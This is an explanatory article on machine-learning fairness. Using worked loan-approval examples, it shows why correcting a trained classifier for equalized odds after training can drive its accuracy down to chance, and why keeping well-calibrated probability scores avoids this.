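# Why correcting a discriminatory model for equalized odds after training can reduce its accuracy to chance

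## What does it mean to correct a trained model for equalized odds?

Equalized odds is a fairness requirement for models that make yes-or-no predictions about people. A model meets it when its error rates are the same in every group being compared, such as men and women. A common way to meet it is to train a model for accuracy alone and then adjust its outputs, group by group, until the error rates match. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed both the requirement and the adjustment. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) showed that the adjustment can reduce a highly accurate model's accuracy to chance, even when an accurate and fair model exists for the same data.

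### A loan model and its errors

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. For each applicant, it has features X, such as income, credit history and past addresses. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The protected attribute A, here sex, defines the groups whose error rates the bank compares. The bank uses a learning algorithm to fit a model to past applicants, whose outcomes it knows, and then applies the model to new ones.

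Some models output a hard label, Ŷ, which is either 1 ("will repay") or 0 ("will not repay"). Others output a score, usually an estimated probability of repayment, which the bank turns into a label by approving everyone above a chosen threshold. The adjustment has a version for each kind of output, and the version for hard labels is simpler.

Withholding A from the model does not make it fair. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One such feature predicts a person's sex only weakly, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they predict it quite well. A model without access to A can therefore make essentially the same predictions as a model with it.

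Two rates describe the errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the model labels positive, which here means the share of repayers whom the bank approves. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that the model labels positive, here the defaulters whom the bank approves. A good lender wants the first near 1 and the second near 0. (Some work on credit treats default as the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of the two rates. *Classification* lists this as a frequent source of confusion.)

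Training means searching for a model with a low average loss, a number that measures how bad each prediction is. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of mistakes. The squared loss applies to scores and equals the squared distance between the score and the outcome. A score of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01 if the applicant repays and 0.81 if the applicant defaults.

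A model is Bayes optimal if no other function of the available features has a lower expected loss. Under the 0-1 loss, such a model labels an applicant 1 when the probability of repayment, given the features, is above one half. Under the squared loss, its score is that probability itself. An applicant with a 51% chance of repaying and another with a 99% chance therefore get the same label under the 0-1 loss but very different scores under the squared loss. Even a Bayes optimal model makes mistakes, because two people with identical features can behave differently.

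Training usually doesn't produce the best possible model. An algorithm searches only within a hypothesis class, the set of models it may choose from, such as linear models that use few features. Even the best model in that class may be much worse than the best possible one. Woodworth and colleagues regard some such restriction as essential when learning from a finite amount of data.

The constant predictor, which gives everyone the same output, is at the bottom of the scale. If outcomes are balanced, so that half of all applicants repay, approving everyone is right 50% of the time and so is approving no one, and "chance" means this 50% accuracy.

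### Equal error rates instead of equal approval rates

Demographic parity is a simpler idea of fairness that requires approving the same share of each group. Hardt and colleagues rejected it for two reasons, which they credit to earlier work by Cynthia Dwork and others. First, a bank could satisfy it by picking creditworthy men carefully and women carelessly, as long as it approved the same percentage of each. A bank with little data on women would end up doing this even without malice. Second, demographic parity can forbid a perfect model. If women repay more often than men, lending to exactly the people who will repay means approving a larger share of women, which demographic parity does not allow.

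Equalized odds compares like with like. Among people who would repay, men and women must have the same chance of approval, and the same must hold among people who would default:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = 1)

The first line equates the true positive rates across groups, and the second equates the false positive rates. Once you know whether someone repays, the model's label gives no further information about that person's sex. A perfect model always satisfies equalized odds, since its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in every group. Equal opportunity, also from Hardt and colleagues, is a weaker requirement that keeps only the first line. It protects people who would repay but doesn't constrain how the model treats people who would default.

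Hardt and colleagues compared these rules using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They calculated how much of its maximum profit a hypothetical lender would keep under each rule if it broke even when 82% of borrowers avoided default. The lender would keep 69.8% under demographic parity, 80.2% under equalized odds and 92.8% under equal opportunity. With a single threshold for everyone and no fairness rule, it would keep 99.3%.

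A standing objection to equalized odds is that when repayment rates differ between groups, even an optimal model will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal makes predictions worse for some people than they need to be. *Classification* replies that unequal error rates burden groups unequally, and that the heavier burden may fall on groups already at a disadvantage. Hardt and colleagues add that equalized odds gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions, because a lender that predicts badly for one group loses money on all groups and, unlike the applicants, can pay for better data. Neither argument helps if the recorded outcome Y is unreliable or biased.

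### Three places to intervene

A developer can try to make a model fairer before training, by reweighting or transforming the data, or during training, by adding the fairness requirement to what the algorithm optimizes. The developer can also leave the trained model alone and change its outputs, which is called post hoc correction. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, counted 212 that intervene during training, 123 before it and 56 after it. Some publications fall into more than one group.

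### How the correction works

Post hoc correction starts with a base model that a developer trained for accuracy, with no fairness requirement. It then applies a derived predictor, a rule whose output depends only on the base model's output, A and, if needed, randomness. The rule does not use the features X directly.

With hard labels, such a rule uses only the applicant's group, man or woman, and the base label, yes or no. That makes four kinds of applicant, so the rule consists of four numbers, the probability of approval for each kind. In *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019) describe applying the rule by looking up a person's group and base label and then approving them with the corresponding probability.

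Take one group, and write F and T for the base model's false and true positive rates in it. Let p₁ be the new probability of approval for people with a base label of yes, and p₀ the probability for those with a no. The new rates are then

new TPR = T·p₁ + (1 − T)·p₀

new FPR = F·p₁ + (1 − F)·p₀

The first equation holds because the original model approved a share T of the repayers, who now get approval with probability p₁, and rejected the remaining 1 − T, who now get it with probability p₀. The second equation is the same sum for defaulters.

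It helps to draw this, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical one. Four settings of the probabilities use no coin at all:

- Deny everyone (p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0): the point (0, 0).
- Keep every base label (p₀ = 0, p₁ = 1): the point (F, T).
- Approve everyone (p₀ = 1, p₁ = 1): the point (1, 1).
- Reverse every base label (p₀ = 1, p₁ = 0): the point (1 − F, 1 − T).

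Coin tosses can mix these four policies in any proportion, and the mixtures fill the parallelogram whose corners are the four points. Hardt and colleagues proved that a derived predictor can reach exactly the points in this region. The region always includes the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval, so the decisions carry no information about who will repay.

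Men have one parallelogram and women another, because the base model's rates differ between them. Equalized odds requires both groups to end up at the same point, and that point must therefore lie where the two regions overlap. The overlap is never empty, since both contain the diagonal. Within it, one looks for the point with the lowest expected loss. Under the 0-1 loss the quantity to minimize is

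error = P(Y = 0)·FPR + P(Y = 1)·(1 − TPR)

This expression is linear in the four probabilities, and so are the two equations that set the groups' rates equal. Minimizing it is therefore a linear program with four unknowns between 0 and 1 and two equality constraints, which ordinary software solves immediately. Some corner of the overlap always attains the minimum. Equal opportunity drops the equation for the false positive rates, so the two groups need only have the same true positive rate, which is the height in the drawing.

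### A case where little goes wrong

Suppose there are 500 male and 500 female applicants, and half of each group repays. The base model's (FPR, TPR) is (0.15, 0.85) for men and (0.20, 0.80) for women, so it classifies 425 men and 400 women correctly, an accuracy of 82.5%.

The model is better on men at both kinds of decision, and the women's parallelogram lies entirely inside the men's. At a false positive rate of 0.20, for example, the men's region extends up to a true positive rate of about 0.86. The overlap is therefore the women's region. The error rate at its corners is 50% for denying everyone or approving everyone, 80% for reversing the model's decisions for women, and 20% for keeping them. The best common point is (0.20, 0.80), which gives the model's current false positive and true positive rates for women.

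Their decisions don't change. To bring the men to the same point, the bank flips each man's label with a probability of 1/14, or about 7.1%. In the notation above, p₁ is 13/14 and p₀ is 1/14. The men's true positive rate becomes 0.85 × 13/14 + 0.15 × 1/14 = 0.80, and their false positive rate becomes 0.15 × 13/14 + 0.85 × 1/14 = 0.20.

| | FPR | TPR | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, base model | 0.15 | 0.85 | 425 of 500 |
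| Men, after correction | 0.20 | 0.80 | 400 of 500 |
| Women, before and after | 0.20 | 0.80 | 400 of 500 |

On average, the correction changes the decisions for about 36 men. About 30 of those decisions had been right and 5 wrong, so the change leaves 25 fewer correct decisions and lowers overall accuracy from 82.5% to 80%.

The loss of two and a half points is small, but no woman is better off, because the correction closed the gap by making the bank's decisions about men worse. The user guide of Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, warns of this effect and calls it "leveling down", as philosophers do. It happens because no derived predictor can move a group beyond its own parallelogram, so the group with the worst predictions limits how good the predictions for every other group can be.

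### Why people use it

To set up the correction, a bank needs to know how often each of the eight combinations of base label, sex and outcome occurs, which it can estimate from a sample of past cases. To apply the correction to a new applicant, it needs only the base label and the applicant's sex. It doesn't have to retrain the model or look at the features. Since the setup uses only aggregate figures, Hardt and colleagues note that a bank could even do it in a privacy-preserving way.

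This matters most to organizations that did not build the model they use. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that a vendor may retrain on its own schedule or offer only an interface that returns predictions, and in either case the customer cannot intervene during training. Free, ready-made software is also available. Fairlearn has a version that works on scores, and AIF360, another open-source toolkit, includes the hard-label linear program. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes this type of correction as a standard tool for enforcing constraints on error rates.

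The correction has practical drawbacks. Two applicants with the same record can get different answers by chance, which the Alan Turing Institute's *Equalised Odds Post-Processing* lists first among the method's limitations. The bank must know each applicant's sex when it decides, which the law may not permit. It must also apply different rules to men and women, which Fairlearn's guide warns might count as disparate treatment under American anti-discrimination law or as direct discrimination under European law.

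Hardt and colleagues advised investing in better features and more data first, and correcting a model's outputs only when that is no longer an option. They also warned that the corrected model need not be good in any absolute sense. The linear program finds the best fair predictor derived from Ŷ and A. A fair model that makes better use of X may exist, but the program cannot find it because X is not among its inputs.

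## How can a model that is right 90% of the time fall to 50% after correction?

Woodworth and colleagues proved that this drop can happen, using an example with one outcome, one protected attribute and one yes-or-no feature. The base model is Bayes optimal under the 0-1 loss, so the drop is not caused by small samples or bad training.

Half of all applicants repay. The protected attribute A matches the outcome Y with probability 1 − ε, where ε is some number between 0 and 1/4. The feature X also matches Y, but a little less often:

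P(Y = 1) = 1/2

P(A = y | Y = y) = 1 − ε

P(X = y | Y = y) = 1 − 2ε

A and X are independent given Y, so among people with the same outcome, knowing someone's A doesn't help to guess their X.

When ε = 0.1, A matches the outcome 90% of the time and X matches it 80% of the time. In the bank example, A is 1 for women and 0 for men, and X = 1 means a clean payment record. Of 1,000 applicants, 500 repay, and 450 of those are women. The other counts follow by multiplication. For example, 80% of the 450 women who repay, or 360, have a clean record.

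| | Repay (Y = 1) | Default (Y = 0) | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, clean record (A = 1, X = 1) | 360 | 10 | 97.3% |
| Women, flawed record (A = 1, X = 0) | 90 | 40 | 69.2% |
| Men, clean record (A = 0, X = 1) | 40 | 90 | 30.8% |
| Men, flawed record (A = 0, X = 0) | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |

In this artificial population, 90% of women repay and only 10% of men do. Real gaps are usually smaller. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) examined seven fairness datasets, in which the widest gap between two groups was 73% versus 18%.

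### Why training ignores the payment record

A model makes the fewest mistakes by predicting the more common outcome in each row of the table. That outcome is repayment in both rows of women and default in both rows of men, so the most accurate model approves every woman and rejects every man. Its prediction is always A, and it is correct for 360 + 90 + 90 + 360 = 900 people, or 90%.

A woman with a clean payment record repays 97% of the time and a woman with a flawed one 69% of the time. Both figures are above one half, so both women get the same label. When sex (A) and payment record predict different outcomes, sex is the more reliable predictor and decides the label. This is true for any choice of ε, because the odds that A is right in such a conflict are 2(1 − ε) to (1 − 2ε), which is always better than 2 to 1.

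(A model that output the probabilities instead of the labels would preserve the difference between those two women, and in this example that is enough to rescue the correction.)

"Predict A" violates equalized odds as much as a model can. Among applicants who would repay, it approves all of the women and none of the men, and it does the same among those who would default. Woodworth and colleagues call a model α-discriminatory if its true and false positive rates each differ between groups by at most α. The smallest α that fits "predict A" is 1, the highest possible value.

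### What the correction has to work with

The bank now applies a post hoc correction. Of the eight combinations of base label, sex and outcome that it counts for this purpose, four are empty, since no woman has a base label of no and no man has a base label of yes. The other four are:

- 450 women with a yes who repay
- 50 women with a yes who default
- 50 men with a no who repay
- 450 men with a no who default

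These counts don't include the payment record, and the base label adds no information to them because it only encodes the applicant's sex.

In the plot of false and true positive rates, the base model's point for women is (1, 1), because it approves all of them. Reversing its predictions denies all of them, which gives the point (0, 0). The women's parallelogram therefore has only two distinct corners and flattens into the diagonal. The men's parallelogram also flattens into the diagonal, because the base model's point for men is (0, 0) and its reverse is (1, 1).

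The equations for the corrected rates give the same result. For women, F and T are both 1, so the new true and false positive rates are both p₁. For men, F and T are both 0, so both new rates are p₀. Equalized odds then requires the women's p₁ to equal the men's p₀, so every applicant gets a loan with the same probability r, whatever their sex or record.

The corrected model is a constant predictor, which approves everyone with the same probability r. On average, it correctly approves 500r of the 500 repayers and correctly rejects 500(1 − r) of the 500 defaulters, so it is right about 500 of the 1,000 people, or 50%, whatever r is. A linear program normally finds the most accurate correction, but here every allowed correction is equally accurate.

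Relaxing the constraint to equal opportunity, which requires only equal true positive rates, would not help. The women's true positive rate is p₁ and the men's is p₀, so making them equal already gives everyone the same r.

### Ten points for fairness, thirty for correcting too late

The bank could have used an accurate and fair model from the start. Suppose it ignores sex and approves exactly the applicants with a clean record, which amounts to predicting X. It then approves 80% of both the women and the men who would repay (360 of 450 women and 40 of 50 men), and 20% of both the women and the men who would default (10 of 50 women and 90 of 450 men). Because these rates are the same for both sexes, equalized odds holds exactly, and 800 of the 1,000 decisions are right.

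No fair rule based on X and A does better. Besides an applicant's sex, the bank can use only the payment record, which is equally informative about both sexes. The reachable region for each sex is therefore the parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (0.20, 0.80), (1, 1) and (0.80, 0.20). The lowest error rate with both sexes at the same point in this region is 20%.

The fall from 90% to 50% therefore has two parts. Any bank that wants equalized odds in this population has to lose the first ten percentage points, from 90% to 80%. This bank loses the other thirty, from 80% to 50%, only because it imposed the requirement after training, when it could no longer use the payment record.

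| Average number of people | Predict A (base model) | Predict X | Corrected model, r = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who would repay and get a loan | 450 of 450 | 360 | 225 |
| Men who would repay and get a loan | 0 of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Women who would default and get a loan | 50 of 50 | 10 | 25 |
| Men who would default and get a loan | 0 of 450 | 90 | 225 |
| Correct decisions | 900 | 800 | 500 |

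With r at one half, the corrected model rejects more of both the women and the men who would repay than predicting X does, and it lends to 250 defaulters instead of 100. A different r would shift the mistakes between repayers and defaulters without reducing their total.

### Better data make the avoidable loss larger

For a general ε, the base model is right with probability 1 − ε, and the fair model that predicts X is right with probability 1 − 2ε. The corrected model is still right with probability one half.

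| ε | Base model | Predict X | Corrected model | Price of the requirement | Loss from late correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 80% | 60% | 50% | 20 points | 10 points |
| 0.10 | 90% | 80% | 50% | 10 points | 30 points |
| 0.05 | 95% | 90% | 50% | 5 points | 40 points |
| 0.01 | 99% | 98% | 50% | 1 point | 48 points |

As ε shrinks, A and X both become nearly perfect predictors of repayment, and the accuracy lost by requiring equalized odds goes to zero, but the corrected model stays at 50%. Someone who saw only the first and third models in the last row might conclude that requiring equalized odds reduces accuracy by 49 points in this population, when the actual reduction is one point.

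The population also becomes less realistic as the drop in accuracy grows. At ε = 0.01, 99% of women repay and 1% of men do. Woodworth and colleagues wanted to know whether training for accuracy and correcting afterwards is safe for every population, so one counterexample is enough to show that it isn't, even if it doesn't resemble a typical lender's customers. They concluded that a method meant to be both accurate and non-discriminatory in the general case has to take discrimination into account during learning.

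Performance also falls to this level under the hinge loss, a training loss that penalizes wrong answers and right answers given with too little confidence. With outcomes coded as −1 and 1, the fair model that predicts X has a hinge loss of 4ε, or 0.4 in the running example. The corrected model has a hinge loss of 1, the same as giving every applicant a score of zero.

### Would it help to hide the protected attribute?

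Keeping A, the applicant's sex, away from the model solves the problem in this example. The payment record X is then the only feature left, and 400 of the 500 applicants with a clean record repay. Training for accuracy therefore picks "predict X", which satisfies equalized odds without correction. This might suggest that the whole problem comes from letting the model see the applicant's sex.

Lenders usually build models without protected attributes, but other features can reveal those attributes, as browsing histories reveal sex. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) also lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations.

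A small change to the example shows what such a feature can do. Suppose that each application also contains a feature Z, perhaps a code computed from shopping history, that agrees with the applicant's sex 98% of the time and carries no other information about repayment. Z then matches the outcome in two ways. Either sex matches the outcome and Z matches sex, or both fail to match and the two errors cancel:

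0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.884

The bank trains on X and Z, without A. Z is right 88.4% of the time and X only 80%, so when they disagree, predicting Z is more accurate. For instance, among applicants with Z = 1 and a flawed payment record, about 88 repay and 46 default. The payment record again never changes the predicted label, so the trained model always predicts Z.

This model approves 490 women and 10 men, although it never had access to anyone's sex. It approves 98% of the women who would repay and 98% of the women who would default, because Z doesn't distinguish between them. For men, both rates are 2%. In the drawing, women are at (0.98, 0.98) and men at (0.02, 0.02). Both points and their reverses lie on the diagonal, so the two regions are flat, as before, and correction leaves only a constant predictor with an accuracy of 50%. Predicting X would still be fair and right 80% of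 the time.

The problem can occur even when Z agrees with sex less than 98% of the time. If they agree with probability c, Z matches the outcome with probability 0.1 + 0.8c, which is above 80% whenever c is above 87.5%. Below that level, training selects X and the problem disappears.

Ceccon and colleagues tested how well real features reveal a protected attribute by training classifiers to predict it from the other features. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

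| Dataset | Protected attribute | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| NIH (chest X-rays) | Gender | 0.998 |
| Adult (census records, income) | Marital status | 0.989 |
| Crime (violent crime rates) | Race | 0.985 |
| Adult | Gender | 0.935 |
| Fitzpatrick17k (skin conditions) | Skin type | 0.895 |
| German (credit risk) | Age | 0.794 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 0.694 |
| Folktables (employment) | Race | 0.682 |

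Some datasets therefore contain near-copies of A, but others don't. The AUC values also can't be compared directly with the 87.5%, which is a rate of agreement. Z was also an extreme case because it was related to repayment only through sex. If a feature revealed sex but also helped predict repayment among women and among men, the correction could still use that information, and the loss of accuracy would be partial.

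The bank could also find Z and delete it, which in the example would bring back "predict X". Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, reports that lenders typically remove features they identify as proxies and accept the loss in accuracy. But proxies are harder to recognize when several features reveal sex only in combination. Deleting Z is also a fairness decision made before training, so the bank would no longer be training for accuracy alone and correcting later.

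Hiding A from the correction as well can itself reduce accuracy to 50%. Suppose two groups are the same size, half of each repays, and a signal of repayment is always right for the first group and right 80% of the time for the second. Following the signal is right 90% of the time overall. But the bank must satisfy equalized odds using only the signal, not the group. Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities of a loan after a positive and a negative signal. Repayers in the first group always have a positive signal, so they get a loan with probability p₁, while repayers in the second group get one with probability 0.8p₁ + 0.2p₀. These are equal only if p₁ = p₀, so the bank must ignore the signal, and its accuracy falls to 50%. van Rooyen (2026) proved this result in *Beyond Blackwell* for any level of noise in the second group short of making the signal useless. A correction that uses the group could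 instead flip the signal for a random 20% of the first group, which would make accuracy 80% in both groups.

### When is there nothing left to correct?

Once you know an applicant's sex, the label from either "predict A" or "predict Z" gives no further information about whether that applicant will repay. All of either model's accuracy comes from the difference between the groups, which equalized odds forbids it to exploit.

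You can detect this property by comparing the true positive rate and false positive rate within each group, which are equal when it holds, but not from overall accuracy. The two rates need to be equal in only one group for correction to reduce accuracy to chance. Suppose that the bank approves every woman and judges men by their payment record. It is right about 450 women and 400 men, or 85% of all applicants, and its decisions about men are informative. But the women's region is still the diagonal, and equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the corrected model is again right only half the time.

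The fall to 50% can happen despite a theorem in *Attainability and Optimality* (Tang and Zhang, 2022), which states that if a base model is a non-trivial predictor of the outcome, correction always leaves at least one non-trivial predictor that satisfies equalized odds. The proof assumes that a non-trivial model's true and false positive rates differ within every group. This assumption fails for "Predict A", which is right 90% of the time but has equal true and false positive rates within each group.

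The argument works if we assume that the true positive rate differs from the false positive rate within each group. Each group's parallelogram then has some width, and so does their overlap around the diagonal. When outcomes are balanced, predictors in the part of the overlap above the diagonal are fair and beat chance, though they may be only slightly better than a coin toss if the overlap is narrow.

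## Does keeping the model's probability scores prevent the collapse?

In the example with 1,000 applicants, it does. Suppose the bank trains with the squared loss instead of the 0-1 loss. The best possible model then outputs each applicant's probability of repayment, and there are four such scores:

| | Score | Repay | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, clean record | 0.973 | 360 | 10 |
| Women, flawed record | 0.692 | 90 | 40 |
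| Men, clean record | 0.308 | 40 | 90 |
| Men, flawed record | 0.027 | 10 | 360 |

A single threshold of 0.5 turns these scores back into "predict A". But a bank that still has the scores can set a threshold of 0.8 for women and 0.2 for men. It then approves exactly the applicants with clean records, which is "predict X", with equal error rates and an accuracy of 80%. The correction works without using the payment record, because a woman's score is above 0.8 only if her record is clean.

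The thresholds for men and women have to differ. A single threshold of 0.8 approves 370 women and no men, while one of 0.2 approves all 500 women but only 130 men. With separate thresholds, a man with a score of 0.308 gets a loan and a woman with 0.692 doesn't, although she is more than twice as likely to repay. The separate thresholds produce the same decisions as a rule that approves clean records and ignores sex, even though they look like plain discrimination against women.

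### How correction from scores works

A group's ROC curve plots its false and true positive rates as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. For women, a threshold above 0.973 approves no one and gives the point (0, 0). A threshold between 0.692 and 0.973 approves 10 of the 50 defaulters and 360 of the 450 repayers, which gives (0.20, 0.80). A threshold below 0.692 approves everyone and gives (1, 1). Men have the same three points, at different thresholds.

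The hard label "predict A" has one value per group, so thresholding it gives only the ROC points (0, 0) and (1, 1). According to Fairlearn's user guide, a score with m different values has m + 1 different thresholds. The probability scores have two values per group and therefore three thresholds, and the extra threshold keeps the correction from reducing accuracy to chance.

A bank can also choose between two thresholds at random, which reaches any point on the straight line between their points on the ROC curve. The reachable region for a group is the convex hull of its ROC curve, the smallest region without dents that contains the curve. Equalized odds requires a point that lies in both groups' regions. At each false positive rate, the upper edge of this overlap is the lower of the two hulls, so the group with the worse predictions again sets the limit. Hardt and colleagues note that when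 the curves are smooth, finding the best point is no longer a linear program, but a simple numerical search works. For equal opportunity and smooth curves, one fixed threshold per group is enough.

The running example needs no randomness because the two curves coincide, but the variant in which the bank hides sex from the model does. In that variant, the model sees the payment record X and the feature Z, which agrees with the applicant's sex 98% of the time. The optimal scores given X and Z are 0.968 (clean record) and 0.656 (flawed record) for applicants with Z = 1, and 0.344 (clean) and 0.032 (flawed) for those with Z = 0. A few women have Z = 0 and a few men have Z = 1, so the two curves no longer match.

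The best correction by thresholds is nearly the same as the old one. For women, the bank uses a threshold of 0.8 with probability 98% and 0.2 with probability 2%. For men, it swaps the two probabilities. Both groups then have a false positive rate of about 0.212 and a true positive rate of about 0.788, so accuracy is 78.8%, compared with 50% when the bank corrects the hard label "predict Z". Using thresholds loses 1.2 points because they always approve higher scores first, even though the few women with a score of 0.344 have clean records and are better risks than the many with 0.656. A rule that could approve the lower score and reject the higher one would reach 80%.

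The correction can rely much more heavily on randomness. Fairlearn's guide applies equalized odds across racial groups to a model that predicts whether hospital patients will be readmitted. The ROC curve for Asian patients lies above the others, so to bring it down to the common point, the correction ignores the model for 44.5% of them and instead predicts readmission at random with probability 51.1%. It ignores the model for 7.1% of Caucasian patients.

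### Why perfect scores are enough

Let R be the Bayes optimal score under the squared loss, which is the probability that Y = 1 given X and A. Hardt and colleagues proved that for any population, not just this one, and any loss on the final labels, some fair rule that uses only R, A and randomness does at least as well as every fair rule that uses all of the features. A bank with Bayes optimal scores can therefore discard X and still find the best fair classifier.

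To prove this, take any fair rule and suppose a woman with a score of 0.692 applies. The bank draws another woman at random from those who also score 0.692 and applies the rule to that woman's features instead. All these women have the same probability of repaying, so their features contain no further information about who will repay. On average, this new rule therefore approves the same share of repayers and the same share of defaulters as the original. The same holds at every other score and for men, so the loss and both error rates don't change. The new rule uses only the applicant's score and sex and a random draw, so it is a derived predictor.

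For instance, suppose a fair rule approves women with a score of 0.692 only if they live north of the river, and 30% of them do. The bank could instead approve each of these women at random with 30% probability. Their address gives no further information about repayment, because if it did, the optimal scores of northern and southern women would already differ.

The swap fails with hard labels because all 500 women have the label "yes" even though they don't all have the same chance of repaying. Swapping features within this pool would turn "predict X" into an unfair and inaccurate rule that approves every woman with probability 0.74, whether or not she would repay, and every man with probability 0.26.

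The argument extends beyond equalized odds to any fairness requirement that depends only on how often each combination of prediction, protected attribute and outcome occurs. Hardt and colleagues call such a requirement oblivious. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) uses the same proof for predictors that must be calibrated as well as have equal error rates. If a predictor is calibrated, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7, for example, turn out to be positives. Tang and Zhang's guarantee of optimality likewise applies to corrections that start from the Bayes optimal score.

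### How close to perfect must the scores be?

No bank knows the true probabilities. Hardt and colleagues therefore bounded the damage from using an imperfect score R̂ in place of the optimal score R*. Their measure of the difference is the conditional Kolmogorov distance:

d(R̂, R*) = the maximum over a, y and t of | P(R̂ > t | A = a, Y = y) − P(R* > t | A = a, Y = y) |

In words, take one of four groups, such as women who default, and a threshold t. Compare the share of the group above t under the two scores. The distance is the largest gap for any group and any threshold. For a loss between 0 and 1, the best correction of R̂ then satisfies

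expected loss ≤ expected loss of the best fair predictor + 2√2 · d(R̂, R*)

The factor comes from the geometry of the ROC plot. If the true and false positive rates can each be off by d, a point on the curve can move by up to √2·d. Finding a point that both groups can reach may increase this distance to 2d, and converting it into expected loss multiplies it by at most another √2.

Hardt and colleagues wrote that this result can justify training without a fairness constraint and correcting afterwards. That justification holds only for scores very close to optimal. In the running example, the best fair predictor is wrong 20% of the time and a constant predictor 50%, so the bound guarantees better-than-chance accuracy only if the distance is below 0.30/2.83, or about 0.106.

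A score of 0.9 for every woman and 0.1 for every man depends only on A, so correction reduces it to a constant predictor. Yet the score is good by ordinary standards. It gives the correct repayment rate for each sex, differs from an applicant's true probability by 0.11 on average, and has a squared loss of 0.090, when the lowest possible value is 0.075. Its distance from the optimal score is 0.8. Among women who default, for example, only 20% have an optimal score above 0.8, while this score is above 0.8 for all of them. The bound on the error rate is then 0.20 + 2.83 × 0.8, or 246%, so it guarantees nothing.

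A large distance doesn't always harm the correction, either. Suppose the four scores were 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1 instead of 0.973, 0.692, 0.308 and 0.027. The distance is again 0.8, since 80% of the women who repay have an optimal score above 0.95 and none has a new score that high. Yet the new scores rank the applicants within each sex exactly as the optimal ones do, so they have the same ROC curves, and separate thresholds still recover "predict X". The correction needs a score that separates likely repayers from unlikely ones within each group. Accurate numbers are sufficient for that but not necessary.

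### When training produces a score that depends only on sex

Ordinary training can produce the score of 0.9 for women and 0.1 for men. Woodworth and colleagues showed this in a second example, which keeps the same population and the squared loss but limits the hypothesis class to linear models that may use only one feature. The model must choose between sex and the payment record. With ε = 0.1, the best model of each kind is

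using sex: 0.8·A + 0.1

using the payment record: 0.6·X + 0.2

The model that uses sex has a squared loss of 0.09 and the one that uses the payment record has 0.16, so training for accuracy picks the model that uses sex, although the other would have been fair. The resulting scores depend only on sex, so the best fair prediction that the correction can make from them is 0.5 for everyone, with a squared loss of 0.25.

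Woodworth and colleagues also used a softer and more common limit than allowing only one feature. The model may use both features, w₁X + w₂A + b, but the absolute values of the two weights must add up to no more than 1/2 − 2ε, which is 0.3 when ε = 0.1. Limits of this kind keep a model from fitting the noise in a small sample. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the trained model puts all the weight on A whenever ε is between 0.08 and 0.25. At ε = 0.1, even the last bit of weight reduces the loss more on A than it would on X. The trained model is then 0.3·A + 0.35, which gives women a score of 0.65 and men 0.35.

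| Squared loss at ε = 0.1 | Base model | Fair model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, one feature | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Linear, weights of at most 0.3 in total | 0.1525 | 0.1825 | 0.25 |

(For a general ε, the fair model in the second row has a loss of 1/16 + 3ε/2 − 3ε². Woodworth and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, which gives a looser but still valid upper bound of 0.2425 at ε = 0.1.)

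The differences in the second row look small because the weight limit keeps every score near the middle. But with a threshold of 0.5, the base model's labels are still right 90% of the time, the fair model's 80% and the corrected model's 50%.

Linearity itself is not to blame. Without a limit on the weights, the best linear model in this population is

0.027 + 0.281·X + 0.665·A

and it reproduces all four optimal scores exactly. Nor does the limit have to disappear before the correction works. The payment record enters the model as soon as the allowance exceeds about 0.385. With an allowance of 0.4, the record gets a weight of only 0.008, and the scores are 0.700 and 0.692 for women and 0.308 and 0.300 for men. That is a poor estimate of anyone's chances, but thresholds of 0.696 and 0.304 still recover "predict X", and the corrected model's accuracy jumps from 50% to 80%. Such a small difference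 is fragile in practice. A vendor that rounded its scores to one decimal place would erase it.

### Two ways to lose the payment record

In both of Woodworth and colleagues' examples, women with clean records get the same output as women with flawed ones, but the causes and remedies differ between the examples.

With an unlimited hypothesis class, the loss is the problem. Under the 0-1 loss, both kinds of women get the same label. The hinge loss is no better, although it applies to numerical outputs. It consists of straight segments, and for any probability above one half the lowest expected loss is at an output of exactly 1. The squared loss curves everywhere. For a person who repays with probability p, the expected loss of a score s is

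p·(1 − s)² + (1 − p)·s²

and this has its only minimum at s = p. Different probabilities therefore lead to different scores.

Woodworth and colleagues state that Hardt and colleagues' theorem extends to any strictly convex loss, meaning one without straight segments. This is true only if the loss also has no kinks. For example, adding 0.1 times the squared output to the hinge loss makes it strictly convex but leaves its kink at 1. The best output is then still 1 for every probability of 0.6 or more, so both kinds of women get the same score, and the correction collapses as before. The squared loss and cross-entropy, the loss that developers commonly use to train classifiers to output probabilities, have no kinks.

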